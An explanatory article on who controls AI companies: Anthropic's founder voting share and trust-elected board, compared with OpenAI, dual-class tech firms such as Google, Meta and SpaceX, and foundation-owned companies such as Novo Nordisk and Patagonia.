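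The share has no economic value, so its only use is voting. Suppose shareholders vote on a pension fund's proposal that Anthropic publish more of its safety tests. The seven founders first vote among themselves. If four oppose the proposal and three support it, Founder LLC casts all of the Class F share's votes against it. Those votes are 50.1% of the total, so the proposal fails even if every other voting share supports it, including those the three dissenting founders own personally.

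If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares. For example, if one founder abstained and the others split three to three, a proposal favoured by 60% of the Class A votes would also receive 60% of the Class F votes and pass. The ordinary shareholders would then decide the result, so Anthropic's warning to investors that they generally cannot affect a vote "regardless of how they vote" depends on a majority of the founders agreeing.

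The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic issues. The Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%. The founders can vote their own Class A shares, which are about 14% of that class and add about 7 points. When the seven agree, they control about 57% of the vote. If they gave 80% of their stock to charities that voted independently, they would still control about 51.5%.

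A founder leaves Founder LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, such as serious misconduct. As Sataua explains, a member must keep only 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing, or about 4.8 million shares. If all seven founders kept only that minimum, they would still direct a majority of the votes while owning about 0.2% of the company.

The Class F share has no expiry date, but Lichtenberg reports that it ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, the remaining members have the full 50.1%. If four founders left, any two of the remaining three could decide how to vote the share. If both Amodeis were among those three, they could win most shareholder votes by themselves. Ya Libnan mentions the founders "or their successors", so the share might outlast the founders if others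 can take their places.

The share's power covers only some decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose | The founders, through Class F |
| Shareholder proposals and other general shareholder votes | The founders, through Class F |
| Electing the other four directors | The trust, although a board committee and the staff can refuse its choice for one seat |
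| Ending the trust | Holders of 85% of the ordinary shares, or the trust itself with the board's approval |
| Choosing the chief executive or delaying a model | The board of directors |

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the founders' 50.1% to the trust's board majority as if they were part of the same vote. The founders cannot vote out a director whom the trust elected, and the trust cannot vote on shareholder proposals. Between them, however, the founders and the trust can choose every director.

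### Whether the founders took control back

Anthropic says it gives the founders this power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Wise objects that public shareholders have to take this on faith, since they can do nothing if it is wrong. Another objection is that the founders won praise in 2023 for ceding control and then took some of it back three years later. Whether this objection is fair depends on how many votes they had before the listing.

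The seven founders had no special votes before the new stock, which Weinberg and Pau reported would give Anthropic's leaders extra voting power. Their ordinary shares gave them about 14% of the general vote. They had more influence over the board because, as loops found, holders of common stock voted separately from the outside investors, who held preferred stock, to elect the two Amodeis.

Preferred stock normally becomes common stock when a company goes public. The founders would then have been a small minority among the shareholders electing those directors, and they could have lost both seats.

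| | Before the listing | After it, without Class F | After it, with Class F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' part of the general vote | About 14% | About 14% | About 57% |
| Directors the founders could choose | Probably 2 of 7, with other common shareholders | None without outside support | 3 of 7 |
| Directors the trust could choose | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The founders therefore used the new share to regain a voting majority from investors, having presumably held one in 2021. They did not use it to take back the seats they had given to the trust.

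The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement, so those investors had a chance to object. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* reported the same month that employees would get special stock to break ties on some issues. Investors who expected to make a lot of money from the listing had little reason to delay it over votes they might never need.

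The new share is harder to reconcile with what Amodei wrote in January. In a passage quoted on the blog *soup of numbers and operations*, he said those leading AI's economic boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". By November he and his colleagues had promised to give away most of their wealth but had more than tripled their voting power. He might reply that the trust already had the most important power, and that any votes the founders declined would have gone to fund managers who cared less about the mission. That is a reasonable defence of keeping the votes from investors, but the founders could have given them to the trust.

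Anthropic's record offers some evidence that its leaders will turn down money. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities. According to its filing, it also chose not to build "commercially attractive" image and video generators so it could use its computing power for research and safety. These decisions are evidence of good stewardship, but Anthropic made them when the founders had only 14% of the vote, so they are also evidence that the founders could be good stewards without a majority.

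The founders might need more protection now, because shareholders in a listed company can be less patient than private investors who knew them and accepted their plans. But even without the Class F share, public shareholders could not have replaced the four directors chosen by the trust. The share mainly benefits the founders by securing the other three seats, two of which the Amodeis hold.

It also gives them a check on the trust. A Delaware company generally needs approval from both its board and its shareholders to merge with another. If the trust's directors and the public shareholders wanted to sell Anthropic, the founders could use their 50.1% to block the sale. That would protect the mission if the buyer were careless and the trustees had stopped putting the mission first, but it would also let the founders keep their company even if the trustees were right to sell.

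Power shared by seven people is at least safer than power held by one. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree before he can direct the share. The other founders may be slow to vote against him, since they all work at the company he runs, one is his sister, and the group has stayed together since leaving OpenAI. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic "indefinitely".

### Money at one company, votes at the other

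The earlier inequality covers the case of a rich founder who cared little about money and did not want to be bound. Such a founder would happily pledge 80% of a fortune and ask for more votes. A sincere founder who thought investors were the main danger to the mission might do the same. The pledge and the new share are therefore weak evidence that the founders meant to be bound. The four seats they left with the trust are better evidence. In 2026 the founders had enough influence to win approval for a voting majority but did not take those seats, although taking them would have required the trust's consent or a very large shareholder vote.

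Altman gave up shares and kept his position, while Anthropic's founders pledge the money and keep the votes.

| | Sam Altman | Each Anthropic founder |
|---|---|---|
| Direct stake in the company | None | About $19.9 billion at the offer price |
| Money already forgone | Probably tens of billions of dollars in gains | None known |
| Promised to charity | At least half his wealth | 80% of their Anthropic shares |
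| Shareholder votes | Almost none | One of seven votes on how to cast 50.1%, plus their own shares |

Altman has given up more money so far, because he probably cannot recover most of what he missed, whereas Anthropic's founders can still keep everything. He also has less voting power, because he has no shares with which to elect directors who support him. But Anthropic's founders gave their board's majority to an outside body, which OpenAI's founders never did, and Altman sits on the nonprofit board that appoints OpenAI's directors.

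The founders' shares also affect how much they could lose by being cautious. If delaying a model cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, each founder's stake would fall by about $2 billion. A founder who meant to keep the pledge would personally lose only about $400 million, and charities would lose the rest. Altman would lose almost nothing directly from a similar fall at OpenAI. But even an Anthropic founder who sincerely meant to keep the pledge might hesitate to delay the model, because a lower share price would leave less to give away.

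## How this compares with founder control at other companies

How much the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave up depends partly on what founders in their position usually keep. At the largest technology companies, founders tend to keep both a fortune in shares and enough votes to choose the board. A few founders in other industries have instead given their companies away permanently.

### Ten votes a share

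A company is dual-class if some of its ordinary shares carry extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 10% of the shares, with ten votes each, and everybody else's shares carry one vote each. The founder has 100 votes for every 90 the others have, which is 53% of the total and enough to elect the whole board. With ten votes a share, a founder needs just over 9% of the shares for a majority. With 30 votes a share, the ratio Renaissance Capital gives for the software company Navan in 2025, about 3.2% is enough.

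Extra-vote shares usually turn into ordinary ones when the holder sells or gives them away. If the founder in this example sold half, the remaining shares would carry 34% of the vote. Most dual-class founders therefore must keep a large stake to stay in control, whereas Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all of their stake and still keep the votes of their Class F share.

Google made the arrangement respectable among technology companies. In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, published for its 2004 listing, Larry Page and Sergey Brin told investors that shares with ten votes each would make the company harder to take over and easier to run for the long term. They and Eric Schmidt, the chief executive, would have 37.6% of the votes, and all the executives and directors together would have 61.4%. The founders expected their own control to grow as other holders sold, and they later proposed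 a class of shares with no votes so that new stock would not dilute their control. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement*, Page and Brin now have 52.7% of the votes in Google's parent company, although neither is its chief executive. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, put their combined holding at less than 11% of the stock.

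Mark Zuckerberg has 60.8% of the votes at Meta, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), and about 13.5% of the stock, calculated from its share counts. A proposal to give every share one vote won 84% support from outside shareholders in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, but it cannot pass while Zuckerberg votes against it.

Zuckerberg has also made gestures that resemble those at OpenAI and Anthropic. His salary is $1 a year, and in 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. The next year Facebook planned a new class of non-voting stock that would have let him give shares away without losing control. It dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued. A founder can therefore take a small salary and make a large charitable pledge while still strongly wanting to stay in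 charge.

Snap, which owns Snapchat, sold non-voting shares to the public. Snap's *2025 Annual Report* states that founders Evan Spiegel and Bobby Murphy had over 99% of the votes at the end of 2025, and warns that Spiegel alone may be able to control the company.

Elon Musk has gone further at SpaceX, which listed in 2026. He owned about 42% of the equity in April (The Next Web, *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control*, 2026), but he held 85.1% of the votes before the offering (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026) and roughly 82.4% afterwards (Fortune, 2026). *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026) quotes a clause under which only holders of the extra-vote Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. At other dual-class companies, the board can at least try to dismiss a founder, even if the founder can then replace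 the directors (Miami Herald, *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*).

### How common this is, and how it ages

Founder control of this kind used to be rare. According to Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), only three of the 61 American technology companies that went public in 2004 had more than one class of share, and Google was one of them. In 2025, 15 of 31 did. So it would have been normal for the founders of an AI company to ask for extra votes, but it was about as common to go without them.

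Founders can ask for more control when investors are eager. Renaissance Capital, which uses a different sample, found that dual-class companies made up 32% of listings in the 2021 boom and 14% in the 2022 slump. Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, soon after that slump, and asked for the Class F share in the much stronger market of 2026.

Shareholders in dual-class technology companies have done well on average. Ritter compared the returns on 9,253 listings from 1980 to 2024 in the three years after each one's first day of trading.

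| | Average three-year return | Against the whole market | Against similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, more than one share class | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, one share class | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other industries, more than one share class | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, one share class | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

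"Similar companies" are older listed companies of about the same size and with a similar ratio of accounting value to market value. Outside technology, the two kinds of company differ by less than two points on that measure.

These figures do not show that founder control made the technology companies successful. Investors are more willing to accept few votes in a company they badly want to own, so the most promising companies may have been the ones whose founders could keep control. A few extremely successful companies can also raise an average a lot.

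Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder stays in control for decades. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that investors at first valued dual-class companies more highly than similar single-class ones, but that this premium disappeared roughly six to nine years after listing. Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in a 2018 speech that dual-class companies had similar valuations at listing whether or not their extra votes were set to expire, but that seven or more years later those with permanent extra votes traded at a substantial discount. This may be because a founder's judgement matters most in the early years, and because a founder who has sold most of their shares loses less from bad decisions. Jackson's finding is a reason to worry about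 the Class F share, which has no expiry date.

However, this research measures value to shareholders. A founder who used their votes to delay a dangerous product and one who spent the company's money on a hobby would both look like bad managers in such data. The studies support the claim that long-lasting control frees founders from investors, but they can't show whether founders use that freedom to benefit the public.

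Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, argued in 2004 that dual-class shares would help the company meet its "responsibility to the world". In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Nolan (2026) recounts in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google removed that promise in February 2025. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Page and Brin had enough votes to elect a board that would have kept the promise. Their control protected them from other shareholders, but it didn't stop them, or the managers they kept in place, from changing their minds.

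Anthropic faced the same pressure from the Pentagon and refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's products. The refusal was expensive, and Anthropic's leaders made it before they had a voting majority. No public evidence connects the decision to the trust, so it reflects better on the people running the company than on its structure.

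### Other AI companies

xAI, Musk's AI company, provides the clearest example of a public-spirited legal form that cost almost nothing to abandon. He started it in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, committed to a positive effect on society and the environment. As The Decoder explains, it had to have an outsider assess its progress every year and publish a report. It gave up that status by 9 May 2024, according to TipRanks, a few months after Musk had sued OpenAI for deserting its mission. It did not take the status back when it merged with X, formerly Twitter. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* suggests that the public found out only the following year. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, so the man whom Brockman and Sutskever refused "unilateral absolute control" in 2017 now runs an AI developer from which nobody else can remove him.

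Mira Murati made sure that the other directors could not outvote her at Thinking Machines Lab, which she founded after leaving OpenAI, where she had briefly replaced Altman in 2023. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas, in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*, reported that investors were close to investing $2 billion on terms that gave her as many board votes as all the other directors combined, plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the others four in total. The founding team's shares would also carry 100 times the usual votes, according to Fortune (2025).

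Nnamdi Okike, a venture investor, told Fortune that such a board vote was "quite rare" and that most investors would not agree to it, because the other directors would have no real part in major decisions. But Palazzolo's *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* found that investors were offering better and better terms to founders who had been executives at OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's founders had that background and a successful company, so by 2025 they could probably have demanded something similar.

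DeepMind's founders tried to secure independence after selling their company. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, reportedly promising that its technology would not be used for military purposes. For years, the founders negotiated for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, on the grounds that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

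The laboratory has since become less separate from Google. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Nobody else took the title, and the executive who took over daily operations reports directly to Google's chief executive. Engineers told Nolan that Google was gradually absorbing the laboratory. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

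DeepMind's founders may have been as sincere as anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic. They may even have wanted a stricter arrangement, since they were asking for a structure that would have taken control of AI away from Google. But they had already sold their voting control to Google, which had no reason to give it back. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, told investors about their plan for a trust from the start.

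### Founders who gave control away for good

Shares with extra votes protect a company's mission only as long as the people who hold them want to protect it. The 2004 Google letter cited the New York Times, the Washington Post and Dow Jones as proof that family control can protect a company's values. But the Bancrofts sold Dow Jones to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation in 2007, and the Grahams sold the Washington Post to Jeff Bezos in 2013.

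John Scott, whose family owned the Manchester Guardian, tried to solve this problem in 1936. His father and brother had died within months of each other, and inheritance tax on another death could have forced a sale, so he transferred the newspaper to trustees and gave up any financial interest in it. The Scott Trust became a company in 2008, but its main purpose is still to keep the Guardian independent. The trust has survived partly because it also owned profitable businesses. It sold its stake in the car-sales company Auto Trader in 2014, and the proceeds helped build an endowment that covers the newspaper's losses.

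Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies. A founder typically donates a controlling stake to a foundation, which has no owners, and the foundation runs the company as a business and gives its dividends to science or other causes. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen left his brewery to the Carlsberg Foundation when he died in 1887. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes. Dual-class shares make this possible, so they can protect a charity's control of a company as well as a founder's, such as Zuckerberg's control of Meta.

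Danish law makes these gifts very hard to undo. The founder cannot take the assets back, and the founder's family cannot form a majority of the foundation's board without a public authority's consent. The foundation also needs official approval to amend its charter.

Carlsberg's foundation did get approval for a change. It once had to own more than half of the company's capital, which limited how many new shares the brewer could sell. In 2007 the authorities let it reduce the minimum to a quarter, as long as it kept more than half of the votes. The next year Carlsberg raised money from shareholders to help pay for its part of the brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation gave up part of its claim on profits so that the company could grow, much as OpenAI's did in 2025.

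Patagonia is a more recent American example. In 2022 Yvon Chouinard and his family gave away the clothing company, then worth about $3 billion. All the voting shares, 2% of the total, went to a trust that protects the company's purpose. The other 98%, which carry no votes, went to an organisation that spends the dividends on protecting the environment. The family still helps to guide the trust but can't get the money back, whereas Anthropic's founders can revoke their pledges. After four years, it's too early to know how the trust will behave once the family has gone.

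Researchers have found that companies owned by foundations generally do well. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed Danish companies controlled by foundations performed no worse than others, which is surprising because a foundation has no owners of its own to demand profits. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues found that such companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. This may be partly because founders tend to donate businesses that are already stable and profitable.

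In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies were more profitable where the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers. If that also applies to protecting a mission, it is bad for OpenAI, since most of its Foundation's directors also sit on the company board they are supposed to oversee. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, as none of them is a director.

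None of these studies tests whether a foundation will sacrifice profit for safety. Danish foundations usually want their companies to make money. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground in the American market for weight-loss drugs, its foundation pressed for faster change on the board. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over. This shows that a foundation can use its votes decisively, but this one used them to make the company more competitive.

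### Where OpenAI and Anthropic fall

The two companies' chief executives are much easier to dismiss than most of their peers.

| Company | Founders' part of the general vote | Who could dismiss the chief executive against the founders' wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 52.7% | The board, but the founders could then replace the directors |
| Meta | 60.8% | The board, but Zuckerberg could then replace the directors |
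| Snap | Over 99% | The board, but the founders could then replace the directors |
| SpaceX | 82.4% | Nobody |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 100 votes a share, as reported in 2025 | Nobody on the board, because Murati can outvote it |
| Anthropic | About 57% | The four directors the trust elects, if they all agree |
| OpenAI | Almost none for Altman | Two-thirds of the directors who are not employees |

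An ordinary dual-class arrangement would have given Anthropic's founders more control. They own about 14% of the shares that carry general votes. Ten votes for each of their shares would have given them 62% of the vote and, if they voted together, all seven board seats instead of three. This arrangement would still have been modest compared with those at Navan or Thinking Machines.

If OpenAI were an ordinary company that gave its founders ten votes a share and everyone else one, Altman would have 43% of the vote with the 7% stake that Bloomberg reported in 2024. Brockman's shares, worth nearly $30 billion, would bring their combined vote to about 54%. Instead, OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the directors, however many shares anyone else holds.

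But founder control is partly a norm among companies that succeeded. Many founders never get extra votes, and investors push many out before their companies are large enough to go public. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei's stake of about 2% is one of the smallest for any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. At least on paper, he had less to bargain with than Zuckerberg or Musk.

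The AI founders gave up much less than Jacobsen, Scott or Chouinard did, and left more ways to change the terms. A Danish foundation needs official approval to change its charter, while Anthropic's trust can end without any official's consent. OpenAI's Foundation only has to give California notice before it surrenders certain powers.

The AI companies also needed far more money, and sooner. Patagonia was almost 50 years old and profitable when Chouinard gave it away, and it needed no outside investors. SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI was more than 13 times Patagonia's value. Anyone investing that much in a company that isn't yet profitable will want some protection against bad trustees, and founders who refused it might not have raised the money.

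That is a good reason to sell most of the shares, but it does not fully explain why the terms are so easy to change. Novo Nordisk's foundation kept voting control while other investors bought nearly three-quarters of the company's capital, knowing they could never outvote it. Anthropic's investors accepted a trust that elects most of the board, and OpenAI's accepted a nonprofit that appoints all of it. Both groups might also have accepted a rule that an independent outsider must approve any change to the terms.
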